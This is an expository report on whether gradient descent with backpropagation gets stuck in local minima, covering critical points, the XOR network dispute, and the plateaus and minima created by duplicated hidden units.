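# Local minima in neural network training: when gradient descent with backpropagation gets stuck, and what theory says about batch training

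## Gradient descent, backpropagation and the fear of local minima

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how the network's error would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Since each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, gradient descent can in principle get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere. Researchers raised this objection as soon as the method became popular in the 1980s, and theorists are still working out why training succeeds as often as it does.

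### The network, its loss and its gradient

A network consists of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks of the 1980s generally used a smooth S-shaped curve. In a multilayer network, the units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden because the training examples do not specify what their units should compute.

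Training also needs a single number for how badly the network is doing. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the average over the m training examples,

L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(xᵢ, w), yᵢ),

where Φ(xᵢ, w) is the network's output for the input xᵢ when its weights are w, yᵢ is the desired output, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the two. This average is the training loss, or simply the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the letter to *Nature* that made backpropagation widely known, took half the squared difference for ℓ, and summed over the examples where Petersen and Zech average.

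Backpropagation computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, in two passes. The forward pass computes the output of every unit, layer by layer, starting from the input. The backward pass starts at the output layer, where the derivative of the loss with respect to an output y is y − d, with d the desired value. Multiplying this by the slope of the activation function gives δⱼ, the derivative with respect to the total input of unit j. The derivative for the weight wⱼᵢ, which leads from unit i to unit j, is then δⱼ times the output of unit i. Summing δⱼwⱼᵢ over all the units j that unit i feeds into gives the derivative with respect to the output of unit i, and the same steps then repeat for the layer below. This procedure applies the chain rule in an order that avoids computing any intermediate derivative twice.

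Gradient descent then uses the result to replace w by w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. People often call the whole process "backpropagation". In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) list two meanings of the word: an efficient way to calculate derivatives, and a training algorithm that uses them. They point out that other optimisation methods, such as conjugate gradients, can use the same derivatives. Backpropagation in the first sense cannot get stuck, because it only calculates derivatives. At a bad local minimum it correctly returns a gradient of zero, and the method that follows the gradient gets stuck.

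That method comes in several versions, which differ in how many examples go into each step. Full-batch training ("batch mode" in older papers) uses the average gradient over the whole training set. Rumelhart and colleagues trained this way. One of their networks learned to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six binary inputs. It took 1,425 epochs, or passes through the training set of all 64 possible inputs, and so 1,425 weight changes. Online training changes the weights after every example, so the same number of epochs would have meant 91,200 changes. Rumelhart and colleagues mention this version as a way to save memory. Mini-batch training uses the gradient on a random subset of the data for each step. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes it as the standard form of stochastic gradient descent, the method behind almost all modern optimisers.

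Full-batch training stops where the full-batch gradient is zero, but mini-batch training may continue because the gradients on separate mini-batches are usually not zero there. The exception is a point where the network fits every example exactly. Theorists also study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because a smooth path is easier to analyse than a series of separate steps.

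### Places where the slope is zero

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Full-batch gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. Different kinds of critical point can be distinguished using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the loss curves along a corresponding direction, with a positive sign for upward curvature and a negative sign for downward curvature. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

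*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) sets out the standard definitions. A global minimum is a point where the loss is the lowest the network can reach. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else in some small neighbourhood, so every global minimum is also a local one. Spurious local minima, the troublesome kind, are those whose loss is higher than at a global minimum.

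A local minimum is strict if every other point nearby has a higher loss, and flat if some neighbours have exactly the same loss. Textbook drawings show strict minima, shaped like the bottom of a bowl, but neural networks mostly have flat ones. Take a hidden ReLU unit, double its incoming weights and its bias, and halve its outgoing weights: the network computes the same function as before. *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* (2019) draws the consequence that minima form continuous surfaces instead of isolated points. (Many authors also call a minimum flat when its sharpness is merely low, which is a different property.)

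The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A saddle is strict if the Hessian there has at least one negative eigenvalue, whose eigenvector gives a direction of descent. Some saddles have no negative eigenvalue, such as the saddle of w³ at w = 0, where the slope and curvature are both zero but the function still decreases as w becomes negative. This report uses the term degenerate saddle for these points, which Achour and colleagues call non-strict.

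A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss hardly changes, whatever the cause. It is hard to tell a plateau from a minimum by looking at the loss curve alone. Achour and colleagues trained five-layer networks without activation functions, starting some runs near a strict saddle and others near a degenerate one. The runs that started near the strict saddle escaped quickly, but those that started near the degenerate saddle often stayed at a nearly constant loss for many epochs. Someone watching the curve might well have stopped them, believing that training had finished.

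### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer shows most of this in a few lines of algebra. It has one input x, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output. The weight u leads into the hidden unit and v leads out of it, so the output is uvx. The only training example asks for the output 1 when x = 1, and half the squared error gives

L(u, v) = ½(1 − uv)².

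*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) used this network as a model of much larger ones. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same loss with any number of weights in the product.

Backpropagation takes two lines. The forward pass gives u at the hidden unit and uv at the output. The backward pass starts from uv − 1, multiplies it by the hidden unit's value to get the derivative for v, and multiplies it by v to get the derivative for u:

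∂L/∂u = −(1 − uv)v, ∂L/∂v = −(1 − uv)u.

Both derivatives vanish when uv = 1, and otherwise only when u and v are both zero, so the critical points are the origin and the hyperbola uv = 1.

The Hessian has v² and u² on the diagonal and 2uv − 1 off the diagonal. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the others are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle. As t moves away from zero, the loss falls along the line u = v = t, where it equals ½(1 − t²)², and rises along u = −v = t, where it equals ½(1 + t²)².

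The loss is zero on the hyperbola uv = 1, and a squared error cannot be negative, so every point on the curve is a global minimum. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are still v² and u², and the other entries are now 1. The determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. Its direction is along the hyperbola, where the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue, which is the sharpness, equals the sum of the diagonal entries, u² + v². At u = v = 1 it is 2, the smallest value possible. At u = 10, v = 0.1 it is 100.01, though the network computes exactly the same function. Gan (2026) notes in *Product-Stability* that all losses that depend only on the product of two weights have minima of arbitrarily large sharpness along the curve. This matters in practice because full-batch gradient descent cannot in general settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

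So this loss has no spurious minimum, but it is not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. This loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the origin, halfway between them.

Training can also look stuck here. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at u = v = 0.01, the first 24 steps lower the loss only from 0.4999 to about 0.490, because the gradient near the saddle is tiny. The next 33 steps bring it below 0.01. Training that started at exactly u = v = 0 would never move, which is one reason to start with small random weights.

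Achour and colleagues report that in linear networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the data and with squared error, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. With more layers, every local minimum is still global, but degenerate saddles appear. The three-weight loss ½(1 − uvw)², for instance, has a Hessian of all zeros at the origin. Goodfellow and colleagues add that the global minima of linear networks form one connected set. This is not quite right with a single hidden unit, because the hyperbola of minima in the two-weight example has two separate branches, but a second hidden unit joins them. These results do not automatically carry over to networks with nonlinear activation functions, which are the ones people use.

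### The worry, and three questions inside it

With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent on a convex function converges to a global minimum whenever one exists. Neural networks lack this guarantee. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) explains that squared error is a convex function of the network's output, but the output is not a convex function of the weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other and pass through nonlinear activation functions. Grosse's lecture slides, *CSC321 Lecture 7*, give a more general argument. Relabelling the hidden units of a trained network leaves its function unchanged, so each solution has many equally good copies. If the loss were convex, the average of all these copies would be at least as good as the original. But averaging makes all hidden units in a layer identical, and such a network is nearly useless.

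Petersen and Zech, like most textbooks, conclude that gradient descent is generally not guaranteed to reach a global minimum and may get stuck in a local one or at a saddle point. Rumelhart and colleagues had already called this the "most obvious drawback" of their procedure, though they added that in their experience poor minima were very rare. Minimising a non-convex function is computationally intractable in the worst case, and Achour and colleagues cite a proof that this holds even for training a network of three units. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (2022) notes that even certifying a point as a local minimum can be intractable. However, these results concern the hardest instances and leave open how hard ordinary training data are.

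According to Grosse, fear of local minima kept people away from neural networks for a long time because they wanted a guarantee of the optimal solution. One precaution was to train from random weights and start again if the error did not fall fast enough. Another, which Goodfellow and colleagues mention, was to train the layers on unlabelled data first. In 2026, Lavie and colleagues wrote that simple gradient methods would be expected to get trapped but, surprisingly, do not seem to.

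The worry about local minima involves more than one question, and people often answer one with evidence about another. Whether spurious minima exist depends on the network's architecture, the loss function and the data, not on the training algorithm. A proof or a single counterexample can settle this for a given class of networks.

Whether training ends up in a spurious minimum depends also on the starting weights, the learning rate and the batches. A loss without spurious minima can still trap an unlucky run. In the two-weight network, gradient flow never changes the value of u² − v², so a path can reach the saddle at the origin only if u² = v² from the beginning. Starts with u = −v do run straight into it and stay there, at a loss of ½, but a random start has probability zero of lying on that line. Conversely, a bad minimum may exist and do no harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a generative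 model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, and then computed its loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. They found a second minimum with high error on the line, and when they plotted the route that training had actually taken, it passed well around the spot. (A minimum along one line need not be a minimum in every direction, so the case is suggestive and no more.)

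Petersen and Zech distinguish the training loss from the risk, which is the expected loss on fresh examples from the same source. A low training loss does not ensure a low risk. Lavie and colleagues blur this distinction when they explain the success of training by saying that many critical points are "saddles rather than poorly generalizing minima", since how well a minimum generalises does not affect whether gradient descent can reach it. In one of their examples, they fit polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve, a convex problem without any spurious minima. The training error falls as they allow more coefficients, and it reaches zero when there are as many coefficients as samples. The error on new data is highest at that same point and comes down again only as they add more coefficients. Since optimisation has succeeded completely there, a poor test score alone is no evidence that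 training has fallen into a local minimum.

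## The XOR network: a disputed local minimum

Exclusive or, usually written XOR, is a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the smallest task for which a network needs a hidden unit. Without one, the output depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs, and no straight line separates the points 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. Although the training set has only these four examples, or patterns, researchers disagreed until the late 1990s about whether the loss has spurious local minima.

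Most of the argument concerns two small networks. One has a single hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output, and the other has two hidden units and no direct connections. Both normally use the logistic function f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose value lies strictly between 0 and 1. A unit is saturated when its total input is so strongly positive or negative that its output is practically 1 or 0. Because the output unit cannot reach exactly 1 or 0, many authors use 0.9 and 0.1 as training targets instead.

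### Two failures in hundreds of runs

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained both networks on XOR hundreds of times for *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), a longer report that preceded their *Nature* letter. Only two runs failed. Both used two hidden units and ended in the same state, with correct answers for 00 and 10 but an output of 0.5 for 01 and 11. One of these networks had been trained on each pattern 6,587 times at a learning rate of 0.25. Further training made its weights larger without improving its answers.

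The published weights show that the second input, whenever it was on, switched on both hidden units, so the output unit received almost the same input for 01 and 11. The targets were 0.9 for 01 and 0.1 for 11, and the single output that minimizes squared error over both is their average, 0.5. To separate the two cases, training had to change the weights leading into the hidden units. But backpropagation multiplies the derivatives for those weights by the slope of the logistic function, which is o(1 − o) for an output o and therefore nearly zero when the unit is saturated.

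Rumelhart and colleagues called this state a local minimum. They did not know how common such minima were, but judged them "quite rare", having met only one other case in many hundreds of problems. They add in a footnote that the network escapes at a learning rate of 0.5 or more. This does not settle whether the state was a genuine minimum, since a large enough step can also take the network out of one.

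Rumelhart and colleagues' success rate depended on starting with small weights. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack trained the network with two hidden units for up to 50,000 epochs per run, under 114 combinations of learning rate, momentum (a term that carries over part of the previous weight change) and initial weight range. Failures were few only when the initial weights lay within ±0.5. For ranges between ±2 and ±4, 5 to 50 percent of the runs failed. Kolen and Pollack wrote that Rumelhart and colleagues had been working in the "eye of the storm". They also mapped slices through the space of initial weights, with 40,000 runs per slice, and found fractal-like borders between the starting points that converged within 200 epochs and those that did not. They attributed these borders to the many solutions and the finite step size.

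Very small initial weights may also make training fail. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) cites figures from Hirose and colleagues in which every run failed with initial weights within ±0.05, none failed at ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed at ±5. Bland could not reproduce the strong effect of very small weights. In a recent informal replication, cybertronai's *XOR*, 5 of 30 runs that started within ±0.5 had not solved the task after 5,000 epochs, compared with 1 of 30 for the network with one hidden unit. cybertronai suggests that the original experimenters did better because they nudged stuck networks loose, but their 1985 report describes no such step.

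All these counts are of runs that failed to train within a set limit, which does not prove that they were in a local minimum. Bland complained that authors used "local minimum" for any region with an unacceptably high loss that training failed to leave within a set number of iterations. Whether a run fits that description depends on the learning rate, the momentum and the iteration limit, none of which affects whether the loss has a minimum there.

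### One hidden unit: saddles and global minima

For the network with one hidden unit, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, settled the question with a proof. The output of this network is

y = f(u₀ + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + v f(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

For zero loss, the total input to the output unit must be −2.197 for 00 and 11, which gives 0.1, and +2.197 for 01 and 10, which gives 0.9. Adding the equations for 00 and 11 and subtracting the other two makes u₀, u₁ and u₂ drop out, leaving

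vD = −8.79, with D = f(w₀) − f(w₀ + w₁) − f(w₀ + w₂) + f(w₀ + w₁ + w₂).

D measures how far the hidden unit departs from adding up the effects of the two inputs. If D is not zero, this equation fixes v, and the other equations then fix u₀, u₁ and u₂. Almost any choice of w₀, w₁ and w₂ therefore gives a perfect solution, and these solutions form a three-dimensional region in the seven-dimensional space of weights.

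Every other critical point is a saddle. The saddles form regions of at most two dimensions, so a random start has probability zero of landing on one. The journal version, *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996), concludes that training reaches zero error with probability one. That does not quite follow, because a set of saddles can have zero volume and still attract training from a region with positive volume. For instance, gradient descent on w³ converges to the saddle w = 0 from every small positive start.

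A plot in the earlier paper shows how easily a saddle can be mistaken for a minimum. At u₀ = −0.5, v = 1 and all other weights zero, the network outputs 0.5 for every pattern. When Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers varied each weight separately, the loss seemed to have a minimum there. They found a direction in which the loss decreased only when they changed several weights together, in the right proportions.

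### Two hidden units: minima at infinity

It took longer to settle whether the network on which training had actually failed has local minima. Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, announced a proof that it has a continuum of local minima with nonzero error, but Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers later showed that these points are saddles. Lisboa and Perantonis published five more examples of local minima in 1991. Then Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, proved that the network has none by examining trajectories along which training could escape from a supposed minimum. But a year later, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (the numbers count the units in each layer), proved that the loss has several regions of local minima.

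The two results are compatible because the regions in the second one lie at infinity. They occur where one or both hidden units are saturated for at least two patterns, and complete saturation requires infinite weights. At complete saturation, a hidden unit's output for those patterns is exactly 0 or 1, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. The loss is flat in those directions, and a flat spot can count as a local minimum under the usual definition, which requires only that no nearby point be lower. With finite weights, the hidden outputs for 01 and 11 still differ slightly, and some change of the weights can use that difference to lower the loss.

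So every finite point with nonzero loss either has a nonzero gradient or is a saddle, and in both cases the loss can be reduced from there. A descending path could still head towards one of the regions at infinity without reaching a solution, but the boundary points of those regions are also saddles, so the path can leave and continue downwards. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers conclude that a strictly decreasing path leads from every finite point to one with zero loss.

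They add that this explains why experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima". The computed value of the logistic function is exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17 in single precision, or about 37 in double precision. Beyond these limits, a finite weight has much the same effect in the computation as an infinite one.

Gradient descent may not follow a decreasing path even when one exists. Bland started training from 2,744 points, one for each combination of Boolean functions that the three units could compute, and about 85 percent of the runs failed. Yet a search program found a route from every stopping point to a solution without the loss ever rising. It also found routes out of the five supposed minima of Lisboa and Perantonis. These results are weaker than a proof because the program moved in small, separate steps and could have missed a narrow rise in the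 loss, but they agree with the proofs.

Bland's account of the failures fits the stuck network that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1985. Many runs had ended on plateaus or in trenches that sloped very gently outwards. Gradient descent followed the slope, so the weights kept growing while the error fell by less and less. From a plateau, the route to a solution began nearly at right angles to the slope, almost along the contour lines. From a trench, it typically began outwards along the floor but normally curved later. The 1985 network was therefore probably not at a local minimum, but training it for longer at the same learning rate might not have helped either.

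Adding a penalty for large weights, a common way to discourage overfitting, changes the loss landscape. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick searched numerically for all critical points of the penalised loss. Apart from copies that differ only in the order or signs of the hidden units, they found 61: 17 minima and 44 saddles. Only 4 of the minima classified all four patterns correctly. A likely reason for the minima is that the penalty eventually outweighs the tiny gain from larger weights, so a trench that would otherwise slope outwards forever has a lowest point.

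### Three hidden units and a failed theorem

A third hidden unit might remove the trenches that two leave. In 1992, Yu published a theorem that there are no spurious local minima when the network can produce any desired outputs on its t training patterns. Other researchers took it as proved that t − 1 hidden units are enough, which for XOR means three.

Hamey (1994), in *Comments on "Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima?"*, pointed out a flaw in Yu's proof that left the claim unproved. Yu replied that an extra condition on one lemma would repair the proof. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a counterexample in exactly the case in question, a network with three hidden units and the four XOR patterns, where the error surface has a region of local minima with nonzero error. They also showed that Yu's proof works only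 under an unusual definition of a local minimum.

A related theorem from 1995, which required at least as many hidden units as patterns, stood until Ding, Li and Sun refuted it too in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019). Spurious minima can therefore exist even when a network has enough capacity to fit the data.

### Minima for single patterns and for the sum

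The loss is the sum of the errors on all patterns. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers call a minimum of this sum stable if it is also a minimum for every pattern separately, and unstable if it is not. In the stuck XOR network, for example, raising the output for 01 and 11 reduces the error on one and increases it on the other by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel in full-batch training. Online training follows them one at a time, so the weights keep changing.

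When a network can fit its data exactly, only minima with zero error are stable under online training, because at any other minimum a change of weights would still reduce the error on some pattern. Online training therefore cannot settle at a spurious minimum, but it may keep moving near one and not escape.

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers tried the two methods on the network with one hidden unit, starting exactly at the saddle where all weights are zero. The output there is 0.5 for every pattern, so it is 0.4 too high for 00 and 11 and 0.4 too low for 01 and 10. These errors cancel exactly in the full-batch gradient, and full-batch training made no progress. Online training, with a learning rate of only 0.01 and no momentum, escaped and reached almost zero error. This shows that the order of the updates can matter in a network with seven weights; whether noise from small batches frees large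 networks is a separate question. (With two identical hidden units even online training would have failed to separate them, since duplicated neurons always receive the same updates.)

The cancellation that makes the gradient zero at this saddle also removes every term that could give the Hessian a negative eigenvalue. The saddle is therefore degenerate, and the way down appears only in the fourth derivatives. Even a slight penalty on the weights then turns the point into a minimum. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, used a slightly different loss and found that the point with all weights zero was a bad minimum in networks of one to six hidden units, whatever the size of the penalty.

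Training that starts close to this point is slow even without a penalty. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained the network with two hidden units from random weights between 0 and 0.1, at a learning rate of 0.1. Their targets were 0 and 1, and their loss was the mean squared error, which is 0.25 when all outputs are 0.5. While the outputs stay at 0.5, the gradient for the weight from a hidden unit to the output is proportional to D, the quantity from the proof for one hidden unit. With w₀, w₁ and w₂ all equal to 0.05, D is only about −0.00003.

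Yang and colleagues also trained only two of the nine weights, keeping the other seven fixed at their values in a known solution. Some of these runs got stuck for millions of epochs. The researchers describe the points where this happened as local minima, but a minimum found by varying two weights need not be one when all nine can change.

With all nine weights free, the network did learn XOR. Its loss fluctuated around 0.25 for about 70,000 epochs, even though each step used four patterns drawn at random. It then fell quickly towards zero. A network with 18 hidden units got through this phase no faster. Kolen and Pollack would have counted such a run as a failure because they stopped at 50,000 epochs, although they used larger learning rates.

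## How duplicated neurons create flat lines, plateaus and minima

If a network has two identical hidden units, a smaller network can compute the same function. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, used this fact to turn the best solution of a small network into local minima of a larger one. Their argument doesn't depend on a special data set or a particular loss function. It also accounts for a common pattern in training, in which the loss hardly changes for thousands of steps and then suddenly drops.

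### From a critical point to a critical line

Take a network with one hidden layer of H − 1 units and a single output. One of its units has incoming weights u (counting the bias as the weight of a constant input of 1) and outgoing weight a, so it contributes aφ(u·x) to the output, where φ is the activation function. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. For half the squared error, this is simply the output minus the target. The derivatives for the unit's weights are then

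∂L/∂a = Σᵢ rᵢ φ(u·xᵢ), ∂L/∂u = a Σᵢ rᵢ φ′(u·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Suppose that both are zero, along with the derivatives for all the other weights. We can then replace the unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights u, and split the outgoing weight a into λa for the first copy and (1 − λ)a for the second. Together they contribute λaφ(u·x) + (1 − λ)aφ(u·x) = aφ(u·x), as the original unit did, so the output and all the rᵢ stay the same on every example. The derivative for each copy's outgoing weight is the same sum as before, which is zero. The derivative for the incoming weights is the old one multiplied by λ for the first copy and by 1 − λ for the second, so it is also zero.

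None of this depends on λ, which can be any real number, including a negative one. One critical point of the smaller network has become a straight line of critical points in the larger network, all with the same loss. (Fukumizu and Amari found a second kind of critical line by adding a unit whose outgoing weight is zero and whose incoming weights are zero except for the bias. Its points are always saddles.)

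### One matrix separates minima from saddles

Whether the line contains minima depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Shift the incoming weights of the first copy to u + (1 − λ)δ and those of the second to u − λδ, for some small vector δ. In these proportions, the first-order effects on the output cancel. What remains is a second-order change in the loss,

½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀAδ, with A = a Σᵢ rᵢ φ″(u·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

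A is a square matrix with one row for each input and one for the bias. It is positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive, and negative definite if they are all negative. If A is positive definite, δᵀAδ is positive for every nonzero δ. The factor λ(1 − λ) is positive when λ is between 0 and 1 and negative when λ is outside that range.

Fukumizu and Amari's Theorem 3 assumes that the smaller network is at a local minimum where the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. If A is positive definite, every point with λ between 0 and 1 is a local minimum, and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If A is negative definite, the minima are the points with λ below 0 or above 1, and the rest are saddles. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, some choice of δ lowers the loss at each point on the line, so every point is a saddle. The boundary points λ = 0 and λ = 1 are degenerate saddles because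 the second-order term vanishes there. Any minima on the line are spurious if the larger network can fit the data better than the smaller one.

Fukumizu and Amari fitted 100 slightly noisy samples of 2φ(x) − φ(4x) in their smallest example, where φ is the logistic function. Two hidden units without biases can reproduce this target. The best single unit had u = 0.475 and a = 0.984. With one input and no bias, A is a single number, and part of the line must consist of minima unless that number is zero. Here it was 1.910. Fukumizu and Amari gave each copy half of the outgoing weight and found that the loss was higher at all of one million random points nearby. With two inputs, A often had one positive and one negative eigenvalue, but for some data sets and starting weights both had the same sign.

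*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the theorem to any number of copies, for squared error and smooth activation functions. If A is positive definite, the minima are the points where every copy has a positive share of the outgoing weight. If A is negative definite, they are the points where one share is positive and all the others are negative. Splitting a unit at a saddle produces only saddles. Splitting one at a local minimum with nonzero loss produces at least some saddles, unless the loss is locally insensitive to that unit's incoming weights. Widening a network therefore does not remove the old minimum, but it usually adds saddles from which the loss can decrease further.

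The test with A is uninformative for ReLU networks, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) gives separate conditions under which copying a unit preserves a minimum in these networks. Pairs can also form in ReLU networks during training. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) found local minima at which both hidden units had aligned with the same unit of the network they were trained to copy.

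### Drifting along the segment and leaving it

A full-batch run that reaches a segment of minima stays there, but in online training each example still pushes the weights. If a push moves them off the segment, the slope of the loss brings them back, but nothing opposes movement along it. The weights therefore drift randomly along the segment until they pass λ = 0 or λ = 1, beyond which the points on the line are saddles. This drift is slow, and the downward curvature is still slight just past the boundary, so the loss stays almost constant for a long time and then drops steeply. During the flat part of the training curve, the weights are at a local minimum as long as they remain on the segment.

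Fukumizu and Amari demonstrated this by training a network with two inputs and three hidden units online, starting close to one of their minima. The loss hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the 100 examples (some five million weight updates), then fell abruptly. Two hidden units had nearly the same incoming weights throughout the plateau, and these weights diverged when the loss fell. According to *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020), researchers have reported plateaus in various practical settings since the 1990s, and several have called the symmetry between hidden units a fundamental cause.

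Noise can also prolong the time spent on a plateau. *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020) describes a stronger kind of trapping in a network with two hidden units, in which noise synchronises the units instead of separating them. If their outgoing weights also become equal, the units can never separate again. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, note that units which differ at the start cannot become identical in finite time. They conclude that, under certain conditions on the data, almost every start leads to the global minimum of the training loss. But their proof shows only that this minimum is unique apart from symmetries. It does not rule out the segments of local minima in Fukumizu and Amari's theorem, which arise in the kind of two-unit network that Maleknia and Sato study.

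Training can slow down near such a line without landing on it. In *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, Orhan and Pitkow (2017) draw on an earlier analysis of two hidden units to distinguish this general slowing from plateaus on the line, and consider it more relevant in practice. They trained 100 networks, each with 30 hidden layers of 128 units, on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs. The incoming weights of units in the same layer were more strongly correlated in the ten runs with the worst training accuracy than in the ten with the best.

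That correlation does not show which caused which, so another of their experiments is more telling. Orhan and Pitkow added a penalty that pulled each unit's bias towards its own random target, which makes the units differ. Training improved significantly, whereas an ordinary penalty that pulled all biases towards zero did not help. (The random targets could also keep more units active, so breaking the symmetry may not deserve all the credit.)

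### Deeper networks: mostly saddles

In a network with more layers, a unit usually feeds into several others, and this opens another way down. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out when the construction still gives minima. Suppose that the first copy's outgoing weight to some unit s in the next layer increases slightly, and the second copy's decreases by the same amount. This alone changes nothing, because the copies have identical outputs. Combined with a small difference δ between their incoming weights, however, it changes the loss in proportion to Dₛ·δ, where

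Dₛ = Σᵢ rᵢₛ φ′(u·zᵢ) zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the output of the layer below on example i, and rᵢₛ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of unit s. Reversing δ reverses the sign of this change. Therefore, if Dₛ is not zero, some combination of the two shifts lowers the loss, and the point is a strict saddle. A segment can consist of minima only if the deep version of A is definite and every Dₛ is zero.

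With one hidden layer and one output, the condition on D holds automatically, because a times D is the derivative with respect to u, which is zero at a critical point. In a deeper network, that derivative is a weighted sum of the different Dₛ, which can be zero even when the individual terms are not. If the layer below has n units and the layer above has m, the condition adds nm equations, which is why copying a unit in a deep network mostly gives saddles. Fukumizu and Amari had already noticed the same difficulty in networks with several outputs.

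Minima can still survive duplication, for instance in the last hidden layer before a single output, where D is always zero. Petzka and Sminchisescu generated 20 examples with a network that had two hidden layers of five units. They then trained a network with one unit in each hidden layer on these examples, and it reached a local minimum with a total squared error of 4.817. They added twenty copies of the unit to each hidden layer, which gave the network more units per layer than there were examples and easily enough capacity to fit them all. The larger network was still at a local minimum, and none of 5,000 random directions led to a lower loss. Changing how the copies shared the outgoing weights, while keeping the loss constant, moved the network to a saddle from which it could descend.

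Training from a random start is very unlikely to end at this minimum, where all 21 units in a layer are identical. Petzka and Sminchisescu argue that less extreme examples are hard to construct, and suggest that almost all local minima of sufficiently wide, deep networks are global. Their conditions do not support a conclusion this broad, because they restrict only the minima that come from copying units, and minima could also arise in other ways.

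### Channels to infinity

The number of duplication lines grows factorially with the width of a network. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training runs into them. They trained networks with one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs, using full-batch gradient flow from 100 to 1,600 random starts for each size. In networks without biases, 10 to 30 percent of the runs ended on a segment of minima, with two units sharing the same incoming weights. Networks of different sizes stopped at identical losses, as expected if the larger network only duplicates units of the smaller one.

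With biases, almost no runs ended this way. A bias adds a row and a column to A, so one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others. This probably explains part of the drop, although Martinelli and colleagues report it as an observation, without proof.

In both versions, the weights of many networks grew without limit. This also happens in the XOR network, where hidden units saturate, but Martinelli and colleagues identified a different mechanism. Along routes they call channels to infinity, the incoming weights of two units approach each other and stay finite, while one outgoing weight goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. A channel runs parallel to a duplication line, towards ever larger positive or negative λ, but the loss along it keeps falling.

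To see what the two units compute, write their incoming weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1, and their outgoing weights as c/2 + b/(2ε) and c/2 − b/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the parts with c merge into one ordinary unit. The parts with b form a difference quotient, the difference between two nearby values of φ divided by the distance between them, and this turns into a derivative. The joint contribution of the pair approaches

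cφ(w·x) + b(Δ·x)φ′(w·x).

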